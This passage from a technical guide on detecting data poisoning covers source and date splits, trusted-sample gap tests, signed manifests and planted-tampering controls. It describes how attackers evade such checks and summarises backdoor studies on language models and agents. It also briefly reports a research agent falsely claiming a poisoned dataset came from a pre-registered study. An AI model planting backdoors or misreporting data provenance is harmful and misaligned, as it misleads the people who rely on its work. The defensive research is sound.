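After retraining, the analyst should also test the model on older records, because tests on the newest batch alone would miss damage to what the model learned earlier. *PACOL* (2023) studies continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks from successive batches of data. An attacker can damage what the model learned from an earlier, clean batch by randomly flipping labels in a later one. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning* (2025) finds that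 attackers can reduce performance on past tasks even if they see only the current batch and know nothing about the model.

Yasarathna, Munasinghe and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-validation for detecting label poisoning attacks*, apply the idea to random forests. They study two types of poisoning attack and treat a significant change in performance during retraining as a sign of altered labels. They report that this effectively detected and mitigated label poisoning in their experiments.

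Whether tampering measurably changes a model's error depends on the test records. When Khan and Abusaqer flipped 5, 10 and 20% of the training labels in Fashion-MNIST, a random forest's accuracy on clean images fell by 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points. Monitoring accuracy on clean images would probably have missed all three attacks. With 20% of labels flipped, the error from cross-validation on the altered data would have risen from about 15% to about 32%. Cross-validation is therefore better at detecting these attacks, although it would greatly exaggerate the harm to the model.

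A backdoor might not trigger either alarm, since it changes both figures so little.

Splitting data by date can also limit the effect of an undetected attack. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) describes attacks by how long before the end of data collection they began and how long they lasted, and sets no limit on the number of altered records. To defend against these attacks, the analyst trains a separate model on each period's data and uses the majority vote of the most recent models.

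Suppose twelve models, each trained on a different month of data, vote on whether an email is spam. An attack lasting three months can change at most three votes. If ten models agree, changing three votes would still leave a majority of seven to five, so no attack of that length could have determined the answer. This guarantee applies to each email separately, so it also covers targeted attacks. If each model trains on two months of data instead of one, a three-month attack can affect four votes. The disadvantage is that each model trains on only a small part of the data.

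### One attacker behind many accounts

All these methods work less well if one attacker can pose as many sources. An attacker who flips 80 labels in a single account with 200 emails stands out. If the attacker instead opens 80 accounts with ten emails each and flips one label in each, the accounts look fairly ordinary, because with a clean error of 5%, about 40% of honest accounts of that size also have at least one mistake. Where accounts are free, the attacker can also open enough of them to outnumber the honest contributors, and the guarantee that assumes an honest majority no longer applies.

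The analyst can respond by grouping records by something harder for an attacker to multiply, such as location or device type. Grouping by month is useful for the same reason, because an attacker can open a thousand accounts in a day, but all the records from those accounts in a given month still fall into one group.

Even when only two sources cooperate, one can hide the other. Baracaldo and colleagues simulated two dishonest devices, A and B, and a model whose boundary should have been at zero. A's false records helped push the boundary to 4.54, and B's lay between the true boundary and the shifted one. Removing A moved the boundary back, so the model no longer matched B's false labels. Measured accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, which made A appear honest. The method could still detect B, so they recommend rechecking all the sources that passed whenever it finds a dishonest one. With k sources,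 this can require training on the order of k² models instead of k.

### Forged origins and dates

If the attacker can put other contributors' names on records, the attacker can spread the false labels across all the source folds. In the example with five sources, every fold would again have an error of about 12%. The attacker could also put all the false labels under one honest contributor's name and get that contributor's data deleted.

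Baracaldo and colleagues assume that nobody can forge the provenance, for instance because each sensor signs its readings. But a signature shows only which sensor produced a reading. In their example, a factory that wants lenient pollution rules releases a harmful chemical near its own sensors on days when the air is expected to be clean. The readings are genuine and correctly signed, but a model trained on them learns that the chemical is harmless.

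A site's address can also be too coarse a record of provenance, because a web page may combine its owner's text with comments from strangers. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests filtering comments separately and comparing snapshots of the same page over time to find new ones.

Wang and Feizi similarly assume that attackers can't choose the dates on their records. An analyst who doubts a stated date can use the date on which the record was first collected. Attackers still have some influence over this date, because they can block a genuine record and submit it again later.

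### Slow tampering and tampering from the start

An attacker can avoid a sudden jump in measured error by adding false labels gradually. Suppose the false share of labels rises by one percentage point each month. With a clean error of 5%, the measured error rises by 0.9 points a month. If each month has 1,000 emails, the difference between two months has a standard error of about 1 point, so no single monthly rise looks unusual. After a year the measured error has grown from 5% to almost 16%. Comparing each month with the first one instead of the previous one would reveal the trend.

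That comparison fails if the tampering began before the first record. If 10% of the labels have been false from the beginning, the measured error is 14% every month, before and after retraining. The analyst would see a change only if the attacker stopped, and the measured error would then fall suddenly. Voting doesn't help either, because every model has trained on altered data.

Splitting by source has the same weakness if all the sources share a supplier. For example, if one company labels the emails from every source, its false labels appear in every fold.

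### Honest sources that differ

A source can have a high error without being dishonest. Suppose one of the five sources is a hospital, and a model trained on other people's email misclassifies its appointment reminders as advertisements. The hospital's error could also be 41%. Deleting its emails would make the filter worse for hospitals, but an attacker who knew that the analyst tolerated such differences could pass off the effects of tampering as one.

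Konstantinov and colleagues avoid this problem in their guarantee by assuming that all honest sources draw records from the same population. Konstantinov and Lampert's method allows honest sources to differ, but it gives less weight to any source that is far from the trusted sample, much as it would if the source were corrupt. This can be useful when the analyst cares about only one population. Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method on reviews of 957 Amazon products, using 100 trusted reviews of one product and 100 reviews of each of the others to predict whether a review was positive. The average error across products was 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for training on all the reviews.

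Data also change over time without any tampering. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2024), Yudin, Reddy and colleagues compared methods for detecting such changes with methods for detecting attacks, using data on network intrusions and Android malware. Methods built to detect only one of the two were inadequate for the other. Their own approach gave strong signals for telling the two apart, though they call these results preliminary.

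Data can change greatly over time without any tampering. Wang and Feizi, for example, tested on about 192,000 headlines from the news site HuffPost, published over 71 months in 41 categories, most of which were active in only some of the months. A classifier trained on earlier months will misclassify every headline in a category absent from those months, which could raise its error sharply even without an attack.

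## Comparing the score with a trusted sample

Splitting a dataset by source or date cannot reveal tampering that has affected every source since the first record. To detect such tampering, the analyst needs a trusted sample, secured separately from the training data. The error on a trusted sample estimates the clean error whatever an attacker did to the dataset. If this error differs greatly from the cross-validation score, the dataset or the sample is faulty, or the two do not match.

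### The gap test

The analyst trains a model on the suspect dataset, measures its error on m trusted records, and subtracts the cross-validation score. (It is slightly better to test the fold models on the trusted records and average their errors, because the final model has trained on more data than they have.)

The null hypothesis is that the dataset and the trusted sample are independent random draws from the same population. If this hypothesis is true, the expected gap between the fold models' two errors is zero. The analyst rejects the hypothesis if the gap is larger than chance would explain. The random flips in the first worked example gave a gap of 8% − 16.4% = −8.4 points. A planted pattern that the model can learn usually makes the gap positive.

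Rejecting the null hypothesis doesn't establish tampering, because populations also change over time. Suppose the dataset holds last year's email, the trusted sample holds this month's, and spammers have changed their wording in between. The filter's error might be 5% on last year's email and 12% on this month's, a 7-point gap even though nobody tampered with the dataset. The analyst can rule out much of this change as an explanation by drawing the trusted emails from the same period and the same kinds of account as the dataset. To learn how the filter will do next month, they would need a second, recent sample.

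Data may also have been tampered with when there is no gap. Suppose one sender's spam makes up 10% of all email, and an attacker relabels all 100 copies in a 1,000-email dataset as legitimate. The filter learns to pass that sender's spam and has an 8% error on other email, so the score is 7.2% and the clean error is 17.2%. Now suppose the attacker also flips the labels of about 120 of the other 900 emails at random, and the filter's predictions stay the same. The score rises to about 17% too, and the gap disappears. The trusted sample would still show that the filter gets 17% of emails wrong, but comparing it with the score wouldn't reveal the tampering.

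### How many trusted records the test needs

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to be from its true value. For a model chosen without any knowledge of the m trusted records, and a loss between 0 and 1 on each record,

probability that |measured error − clean error| ≥ t is at most 2e^(−2mt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives the margin at 95% confidence:

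t = √(ln 40 / 2m), or equivalently m = ln 40 / 2t².

Since ln 40 is about 3.69, a margin of 5 percentage points requires 3.69 / 0.005, or about 740 records. The table compares this margin with the standard one for a model whose error is 8%.

| Trusted records | Margin from Hoeffding's inequality | Standard margin at 8% error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.6 points | ±5.3 points |
| 740 | ±5.0 points | ±2.0 points |
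| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±1.7 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±0.5 points |

Hoeffding's margin is wider because it holds for any error rate and any sample size. The standard margin is an approximation that becomes unreliable when the sample contains only a few mistakes.

Neither column includes the noise in the cross-validation score. For a dataset of 1,000 records and an error of 8%, this noise adds at least 1.7 points. If the trusted sample also has 1,000 records, a cautious analyst would ignore any gap below about 6 points.

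To notice a gap reliably, the analyst needs a margin of about half the gap. For the 8.4-point gap from random flips, that takes about 1,050 trusted records by Hoeffding's inequality, even if the score has no noise. Detecting a smaller tampered share takes far more. If an oblivious attacker alters 1% of the records, the gap is at most about one point, so the margin must be smaller than one point, which takes more than 18,000 trusted records.

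### When ten records are enough

The test needs very few records when the gap is very large, as it is with unlearnable examples. Suppose a network scores 99% in cross-validation on ten classes of altered photographs but does no better than chance on clean ones. The analyst tests it on ten trusted photographs and raises the alarm if it misclassifies three or more. If the network were also 99% accurate on clean photographs, this would happen about once in 9,000 tests. If its accuracy on them were at chance, the test would fail to raise the alarm less than once in a million times.

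The attacker who marked emails with invisible characters kept the score at a believable 5% while the error on clean emails was 50%. Twenty trusted emails are enough to expose this. If the analyst flags any filter that misclassifies four or more of them, an untampered filter with a 5% error will be flagged 1.6% of the time, and the tampered filter 99.9% of the time.

A trusted sample of ordinary records cannot expose a backdoor, however large it is, because none of the records contains the trigger. *SAGE* reports results for four clean-label backdoors, each planted by altering 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The models classified about 95% of clean test images correctly and assigned the attacker's label to 90 to 94% of images with a trigger. A larger trusted sample would only give a more precise estimate of the accuracy on clean images.

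### What a few trusted records allow in theory

Trusted records can also help the analyst learn from a dataset they already know is bad. For the newsletter with half its labels flipped, one trusted copy would show which label is correct. If the newsletter makes up 10% of email, 22 trusted emails drawn at random have a 90% chance of including at least one copy.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) turned this idea into a general model called semi-verified learning. The learner receives a large dataset in which a share α of the records, possibly well below one half, are genuine draws from the population and the rest can be anything. It also receives a small number of verified records from the same population.

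An algorithm first uses the untrusted data to produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is roughly right. This works because altered records that resemble honest ones can't shift the answer much, and those that look very different form separate clusters. When the task is to estimate an average, the list has about 1/α candidates, where α is the fraction of records that are honest, so there are about ten if 10% are honest. The verified records are then used to choose the best candidate. The number of verified records needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring the error of one classifier to within 5 points takes about 740 records, while measuring ten at once takes about 1,200 and a hundred about 1,660.

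Charikar and colleagues show that for some problems a single verified record can be enough, because the untrusted data have already narrowed the possible answers to a small region. But the theory is almost no help with a spam filter. They concede that their bound for linear classification is essentially vacuous, since a model that gives every email a 50% chance of being spam would satisfy it.

The best candidate on such a list can also be rather inaccurate when few records are honest. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) prove in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* that a longer list can contain a candidate as accurate as the analyst wants. Picking out that candidate takes a number of trusted records proportional to ln²(1/α)/η⁴, where η is the target error, regardless of how many measurements each record contains. Estimating the average from trusted records alone would take a number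 that grows in proportion to the measurements per record. The result covers only the average of data that follow a bell curve with a known spread, and the untrusted dataset may have to be extremely large.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use trusted records to choose which untrusted ones to train on. In their theoretical version, the analyst fits a model to every possible subset of a given size and keeps the subset whose model has the lowest loss on the trusted records. They prove that as the errors in the false labels grow without limit, the chosen subset becomes free of false labels whenever a large enough clean subset exists. If the subset is a share s of the n records, with s below one half, the probability of success approaches at least

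1 − e^(−2n(1/2 − s)²).

For 40 records out of 100, this is 86%. One trusted record is enough, because a false label in the subset shifts the fitted model in proportion to the label's error. The loss on the trusted record then grows with the square of that error, while the loss of a model fitted to a clean subset stays the same.

The theorem covers linear regression on inputs that follow a bell curve, with more features than trusted and untrusted records combined. About half the labels are false, and they are chosen at random rather than by an attacker. Nobody could carry out the search, because there are more than 10²⁸ ways to choose 40 records from 100. Errors of unlimited size are also the easiest to find, and a real attacker would use smaller ones. For small errors of a fixed size, Driss and colleagues prove that with at least four trusted records, the selected model's error approaches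 zero as the dataset grows. If the analyst instead trains on everything and then fine-tunes on the trusted records, some error always remains.

Their practical method gradually adjusts a weight for each training record instead of running the search. They tested it on models that predict which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer. After they added 10,000 examples flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, weighting the data to suit 3,000 expert judgements restored the model's performance in almost every mixture. The method lowers a record's weight only if it hurts performance on the trusted data, so it would not target a backdoor whose trigger never appears there.

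They also found that, with a fixed number of trusted records, using 250 to set the weights and adding the rest to the training data gave a lower test loss than using all of them for either purpose.

### Picking trusted records out of the suspect data

All these results assume that the trusted records are honest. An analyst with only one dataset might try to obtain trusted records by having people inspect part of it. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested this with 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, altered 10% of each set with a different attack, and gave each set to three inspectors. The inspectors wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean images. The last column below follows from that figure and the share of altered images they missed.

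| What the attacker changed | Altered images missed | Altered share of the images that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 8% | 1.0% |
| Labels and images | 11% | 1.3% |
| Images only | Over 86% | About 9.5% |

Inspection removed most false labels but was nearly useless against clean-label attacks, where the images that passed were almost as contaminated as the original set. The study used small, blurry photographs, and people might do better with larger ones.

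The effect of altered records in the trusted sample depends on how the analyst uses the sample. In the gap test, altering 1% of the trusted records changes the measured error by at most one percentage point. Some defences are far more sensitive to altered records. Zeng and colleagues found that one altered image among 100 trusted ones cut a detector's success from 99.95% to 3%. A method for removing backdoors reduced the attack's success rate to 13% with 1,000 clean images, but only to 82% when eight of the 1,000 were altered.

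If the attacker has altered every record, as with unlearnable examples, any sample taken from the dataset is altered too, so the gap test would show no gap.

Automatic selection has a mixed record. Zeng and colleagues had five existing methods each choose 100 images from the class targeted by a clean-label backdoor. The methods' choices contained between 0 and 94 clean images, while a random choice would have contained 90.

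Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, searches for the split of the dataset on which a model trained on one part does worst on the other, whereas cross-validation averages over random splits. The method relies on altered records being hard to predict from clean ones. They report that it selected only clean images under a wide range of attacks.

Meta-Sift did less well in later tests. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) studied the common case where the analyst takes a pretrained network and trains only its last layers, and found that Meta-Sift let altered images through even for simple backdoors. The paper's own method picks images that lie in the largest cluster of their class at every layer of the network and keep the same neighbours from layer to layer. When selecting 1% of each class, it chose only clean images in 212 of 225 combinations of dataset, attack and share of tampered images.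 It assumes that altered images are a minority in each class.

*SAGE* used Meta-Sift differently, to discard the 1,000 images it ranked least likely to be clean. This caught at most 105 of 500 altered images.

The method in *SAGE* uses verified altered records as well as clean ones. With two clean images from each of ten classes and two known altered images, it found at least 480 of the 500 altered images in attacks without a trigger, and discarded fewer than 1,000 images in all. The two known altered images are hard to find. If 1% of a dataset is altered, an expert who recognises every altered image would examine about 200 images on average to find two. Inspectors who miss 86% of altered images, as Zeng and colleagues' did, would need to examine about 1,400.

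Text seems no easier to screen. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 altered examples into 5,040 ordinary ones for training a language model on mathematics. Most of the filters tested found none of the altered examples, and the best missed more than half.

The analyst also cannot safely leave the judgement to an AI agent. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) describes experiments in which agents doing research came across a poisoned dataset and flagged it in only 6% of 450 runs. One agent wrongly claimed that the dataset came from a pre-registered study, which would have been a reason to trust it.

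### Collecting and sealing a sample

It is safer to collect the trusted records through a channel that the dataset's supplier can't reach. For a spam filter, the analyst's own staff could draw emails at random from the accounts the filter will protect and label them without seeing the supplier's labels. Random selection matters because a sample of easy or familiar emails would underestimate the error even if every label were right.

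The analyst should finish the sample before the training data arrive and keep it secret until the test. Hoeffding's inequality covers any kind of tampering, but only if the model doesn't depend on the trusted records. An attacker who obtains 100 trusted emails can add them all to the training data with their correct labels. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier would then make no mistakes on the trusted sample, however badly it did on other email. The analyst should also write down, before the data arrive, how large a gap will count as suspicious, so that the threshold can't be adjusted to suit the result.

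A cryptographic hash lets the analyst check later that nobody has changed the sample. The hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and constructing a different file with the same string is impractical. Changing even one label changes the string. The analyst computes the hash when sealing the sample, gives the hash to someone outside the project, and computes it again just before the test. If the two strings match, the file is the one the analyst sealed.

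Hashes would also help with web datasets that consist of links. If the people who compile such a dataset store a hash of each image, an attacker who buys an expired domain and puts a new image there can't pass it off as the original. But an image that a website has merely resized will also fail the hash check.

### Signed manifests

A hash is no use if an attacker can replace both the file and the hash, so the supplier can put the hash in a signed manifest. A manifest is a small file that describes a dataset and contains its hashes. The supplier signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

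*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, by Stokes, England and Kane, describes VAMP, a system for authenticating datasets and models that extends an earlier one for photographs and video. The dataset's creator computes hashes of the data and labels, signs a manifest containing them, and embeds it in the dataset or uploads it to a service that records it in a tamper-resistant ledger. Before training, the model's developer checks the signature and recomputes the hashes, in chunks if the dataset is large. The developer does the same for the training software, then creates a manifest for the finished model. Manifests can refer to earlier ones, so a user can trace a model back to its data.

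C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies a similar scheme, taken from an industry standard for media files. It recommends recording the training, test and evaluation parts of a dataset separately, because an attacker could also tamper with the split or with the order in which a model trains on the data. An analyst who hashes each part can later show that no record moved from the test set into the training set.

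Stokes and colleagues contrast these cryptographic checks with statistical detectors, which miss some attacks and raise false alarms. The cryptographic checks reliably catch changes that an intruder or a dishonest employee makes after signing, but a signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone signed it. If a supplier flips 10% of the labels and then signs the dataset, every check succeeds. The same is true if an honest supplier unknowingly collects altered records and signs those. Signing a trusted sample therefore can't make it more trustworthy than it was when it was collected.

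### How tuning wears a sample out

Each time the analyst uses the trusted sample to make a choice, the error measured on that sample becomes a less reliable estimate of the clean error. Suppose 50 candidate filters all have a clean error of 10% and make their mistakes independently. On 100 trusted emails, the best of them will typically make about four mistakes. If its cross-validation score is also 4%, the analyst will see no gap, although the filter's clean error is 6 points higher than its score.

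When the analyst fixes all the candidates in advance, a wider margin solves the problem. For M candidates, Hoeffding's inequality gives

t = √(ln(40M) / 2m).

With 1,000 trusted records, the margin grows from 4.3 points for one candidate to 6.2 for 50.

The margin grows much faster if the analyst uses each result to decide what to try next. Suppose that after every change to the filter, the analyst checks only whether the trusted error went up or down. Twenty checks can produce about a million different sequences of answers, and each could lead to a different final filter. M must therefore be about a million, which gives a margin of 9.4 points. After 100 checks, the margin with the 1,000 records is 19 points, which is wider than it would be with 100 fresh records.

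Driss and colleagues ran into this problem in one experiment, where they trained on about 155,000 human preferences and adjusted their weights to fit 3,000 expert judgements. The first few adjustments improved the model on separate test data. Later ones improved its fit to the 3,000 judgements but made it worse on the test data. They could see this only because they had set aside 547 expert judgements for testing.

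An analyst can do the same by splitting the trusted sample before any training. The analyst uses one part for decisions such as the strength of regularisation and leaves the other untouched until the final gap test. Splitting 1,000 records equally widens the Hoeffding margin for the final test from 4.3 to 6.1 percentage points. If the analyst changes the model in response to the results on the second part, the next test needs new records.

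## Testing an evaluation with simulated tampering

When a check finds nothing wrong, the analyst can't tell whether the data are sound or the check is too weak. The analyst can find out by tampering with a copy of the data and running the check on it. Laboratories similarly run a medical test on a positive control, a sample they know contains the virus. If the result is negative, they stop trusting the test's other negative results.

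### Planting a known alteration

1. Decide in advance what result will count as an alarm.
2. Run the check on the dataset as it arrived.
3. Copy the dataset, alter some records in the copy, and keep a list of them.
4. Run the check on the copy without using the list.
5. Repeat with fresh copies, and delete them all before training the final model.

Suppose the analyst plants the backdoor from the earlier example, ten spam emails that contain an odd phrase and are labeled "legitimate". These emails raised the cross-validation accuracy by only a tenth of a point, so no sensible threshold on the score would flag them. A filter that compares labels with the fold models' predictions would also miss them once the models have learned the phrase. The analyst learns from this that neither a normal score nor a clean filter result is evidence against this kind of backdoor.

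The run on the original dataset is a negative control, which shows how often the check raises an alarm without the planted records. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 by changing only labels. One of them makes a network classify dogs as cats when the image contains a trigger. But a network trained on correct labels also classified 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats, because it sometimes confuses the two animals. Without that baseline, an analyst who cleaned the data, retrained and still measured 6% could wrongly conclude that the backdoor remained.

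A negative control on suspect data is harder to interpret, because an alarm could be false or a real discovery. Some weaknesses also arise without an attacker. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that tested backdoor detectors on deliberately altered models. It reports that untampered models often learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger.

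The analyst should also confirm that the planted records have an effect. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested backdoors planted in AI agents through fine-tuning examples. In one setting, it reports a success rate of 0% with 40 altered examples, 1% with 80 and 97% with 100. If an analyst planted only 40 and a test of the model's behaviour found no backdoor, the test would be right.

### If the check misses all 20

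Suppose the analyst makes 20 copies of the dataset, plants a backdoor with a different random phrase in each, and the check finds none of them. If its true detection rate for such backdoors is p, the chance of 20 misses is (1 − p)^20. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%,

so the analyst can be 95% confident that the detection rate is at most about 14%. Bringing the limit down to 5% would take 59 misses in a row. The same calculation works in the other direction: if the check finds all 20, its detection rate is probably at least 86%.

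The 20 trials have to be independent. Planting 20 emails with the same phrase in one copy is closer to a single trial, because the model either learns the phrase or doesn't.

The 14% limit applies only to alterations that the analyst's procedure could produce, because the 20 are a random sample of only those. A filter that finds none of 20 backdoors may still find 90% of randomly flipped labels. Even the same kind of backdoor can become harder to find when the surrounding data change. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit for language models and tests it on 12 models, each fine-tuned with 30 altered examples. When the ordinary training data came from 20 tasks, the audit wrongly classified 4 of the 12 as clean. It missed 8 with 40 tasks and 11 with 100.

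The details of the check matter as much. Dey and Islam tested a check that counts how many of each image's nearest neighbours have a different label. They measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen false label as more suspicious than a true one, where guessing would give 50%. For the dog and cat backdoor, the figure was 55% when they measured image similarity with a network trained on the tampered labels, and 97% when they used a public network not trained on those labels.

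Results also varied with the classes under attack. Another of their checks compares each image with the average image of every class, as the public network represents them. Deleting the flagged images removed a backdoor that turned trucks into deer, but the attack kept about a quarter of its success on three other pairs of classes. An analyst who had planted only the truck backdoor would have overestimated how well the check works.

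Finding more of the altered records doesn't guarantee a safer model either. On two of the four pairs, Dey and Islam found that confident learning ranked false labels better than their own check did. But for dogs and cats, the model retrained after confident learning had 2.6 times the attack success of the model retrained after their check. A control for a cleaning method should therefore end with retraining and a test for the planted backdoor.

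### Performance against attack strength

A single control tests one attack at one strength. Biggio and colleagues set out a more systematic procedure in 2014, as their alternative to ordinary cross-validation:

1. Specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and work out the best strategy for that attacker.
2. Describe the training data and the test data separately, since the attack may affect only one of them.
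3. Generate a training set and a test set that fit these descriptions.
4. Train and test the classifier, repeat with stronger attacks, and plot performance against strength.

Their model of the data has three factors:

p(label, altered, input) = p(label) × p(altered | label) × p(input | label, altered).

To generate a record, the designer draws a label, randomly decides whether the attacker has altered the record, and then takes an input from the matching group of real or simulated records. Suppose half of all emails are spam and the attacker alters 20% of the spam in the training data. A training set of 1,000 emails will contain about 500 legitimate emails, 400 ordinary spam emails and 100 altered ones. If the attacker can't touch the test data, the test set has the same mix of classes but no altered emails.

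Cross-validation can still supply the initial pairs of training and test sets. The designer adds the simulated attack after the split, so it can affect the training records without affecting the held-out ones. If the dataset already contained tampering, the plot would start from an unknown tampered share instead of zero.

One of their three applications alters the training data of an intrusion detector, which learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm for anything unusual. To get future intrusions accepted, the attacker sends packets with the same mix of bytes as an intrusion but in a shuffled order. These packets are harmless, so they can enter the training data as normal traffic. The detector measures only how often each byte occurs, so it can't distinguish them from the real intrusions.

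Biggio and colleagues trained the detector on 20,000 legitimate packets from one day and tested it on 20,000 from the next day plus 205 intrusions. They then added attack packets until these made up half the training set. They compared two values of a setting called γ, which controls how closely the model fits individual training packets. They measured performance as the share of intrusions detected, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%.

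| Attack packets in the training set | Better setting |
|---|---|
| None | γ = 0.5, by a small margin |
| More than about 1% | γ = 0.01 |

With γ at 0.01, performance stayed almost unchanged until attack packets exceeded 30% of the training set, and then fell only slightly. With γ at 0.5, performance dropped quickly, because the model formed a narrow peak around each training packet, including the attacker's, and then accepted intrusions that matched the attacker's packets. An ordinary evaluation would have favoured γ = 0.5. With the plot, the designer can ask more specifically whether an attacker could get about 200 packets into a training set of this size.

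Their spam-filter experiment gives a clearer example of classifiers with similar initial performance differing under attack, though the simulated attacker changes only incoming spam and not the training data. Eight filters performed very similarly on ordinary email. When the attacker could add or disguise words in each spam email, the filters' performance declined at very different rates, and logistic regression with 20,000 word features did best at every attack strength. All eight eventually failed completely, after the attacker changed between 30 and 50 words per email.

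Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that such results depend on the data used and that their framework gives only general guidance on how to simulate an attack.

### Measuring how many altered records a backdoor needs

The designer of a backdoor test has to choose among many possible triggers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) avoid this choice in *Mithridates* by planting a trigger that should be easier to learn than any realistic one. Their trigger is a random pattern covering 5% of the input, always paired with the same label. They argue that an attacker would have no reason to plant a trigger this large, because patches of similar size can fool a model that nobody has tampered with.

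They plant the trigger in a growing share of the training data and measure how often the trained model gives the attacker's label to inputs that contain it. The share at which this success rate reaches about half its maximum is the model's *resistance point*. They then search for training settings that raise the resistance point without losing much accuracy. During the search, they set the share of altered records to twice the original resistance point. They trained 360 models per task in this search, so the method takes a lot of compute for large models.

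The table gives their results before and after the search. The numbers of records follow from the sizes of the datasets.

| Task | Accuracy | Resistance point before | Resistance point after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% (21 records) | 0.120% (72) |
| Smiling faces (CelebA) | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% (50) | 0.121% (197) |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% (3) | 0.032% (16) |
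| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% (51) | 0.010% (128) |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% (10) | 1.566% (39) |

Three altered images out of 50,000 were enough for the CIFAR-10 model, but altering three held-out images can change a cross-validation score by at most 0.006 percentage points.

Tampering took 10 altered records for the text model and 51 for the ImageNet model, but the text model looks 100 times as resistant when resistance is measured by the share of records altered. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of records matters as well as the share.

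Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested four more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10. All needed a larger share of altered images than the planted one, from 0.018% for a clean-label attack to 0.256% for a trigger that changed size and position. The new settings raised these figures by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7. Larger gains in resistance lowered the model's accuracy, by 15 points for a roughly ninefold gain against the planted trigger and by 42 points for a roughly hundredfold gain. The more resistant settings also reduced accuracy on a class with few training examples, because a model that ignores small groups of altered records tends to ignore small groups of genuine ones too.

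The method can be used on a dataset that someone has already tampered with. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observed no interference between the planted trigger and other backdoors. If the pattern they intend to plant happens to match an existing trigger, the model will react to it before they plant it, so they generate a new one.

The resistance point is not a safe limit, though, because it marks the share of tampered data at which the backdoor works about half as well as it can, and an attacker may be satisfied with a weaker backdoor. It also doesn't measure resistance to attacks on a single chosen input, which need no trigger.

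*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) extends the search for resistant settings to federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server. It tests published attacks instead of an artificially easy one. With better settings for the honest participants, the backdoor from one strong attack kept working for up to 98.6% less time after the attack ended, but accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

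### Attackers who differ from the simulation

The main objection to all these methods is that real attackers need not behave like simulated ones, and there are few real cases to copy. In 2023, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov knew of no publicly reported backdoor attack on a model in commercial use. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) mentions real cases of poisoning, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from its users. Those users did not need the optimised alterations that researchers usually simulate.

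Cinà and colleagues list unrealistic assumptions about attackers as the first open problem in the field. Their example is an attack that requires control of the whole training set, when a real attacker could probably alter only a few records. This is a good reason to doubt simulations that assume full control when the data come from many people, but a weaker one when a single supplier provides the entire dataset.

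Simulations can also make attacks look stronger than they are. Lachnit and Karame found that in the original experiments on the attack they studied, the honest participants' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When they kept the rate constant, the backdoor's lifespan fell by up to 79%, although the model's accuracy fell too.

Average results can hide large differences between targets. Xu and colleagues simulated 900 attacks, each intended to make a network misclassify one of 100 aeroplane photographs as a particular other class, and ran each attack eight times. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded every time and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time. The average is therefore a poor estimate of how often an attacker will succeed if they can choose an easy target or need a particular difficult one.

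These objections weaken a passed control more than a failed one. To rely on a pass, the analyst has to assume that the real attack resembles the planted one. A failure is informative without that assumption, because it shows that the check can miss tampering that a real attacker with the same access could use. The analyst then knows that a clean result from that check isn't evidence against this kind of attack, though the check may still be useful against others.

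Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, concede that simulation doesn't cover unknown or changing attackers. They argue that once the weaknesses revealed by simulation are fixed, an attacker will need more time, skill and resources to find new ones.

A more demanding control gives the simulated attacker full knowledge of the check. Cinà and colleagues warn that few studies of poisoning do this, so the limits of existing defences are poorly understood. When Dey and Islam gave their attacker the defender's own code, the type of check that had done best against the ordinary attack was the first to fail. This attacker could choose which labels to change but not their new values, so a less restricted one might do more damage.
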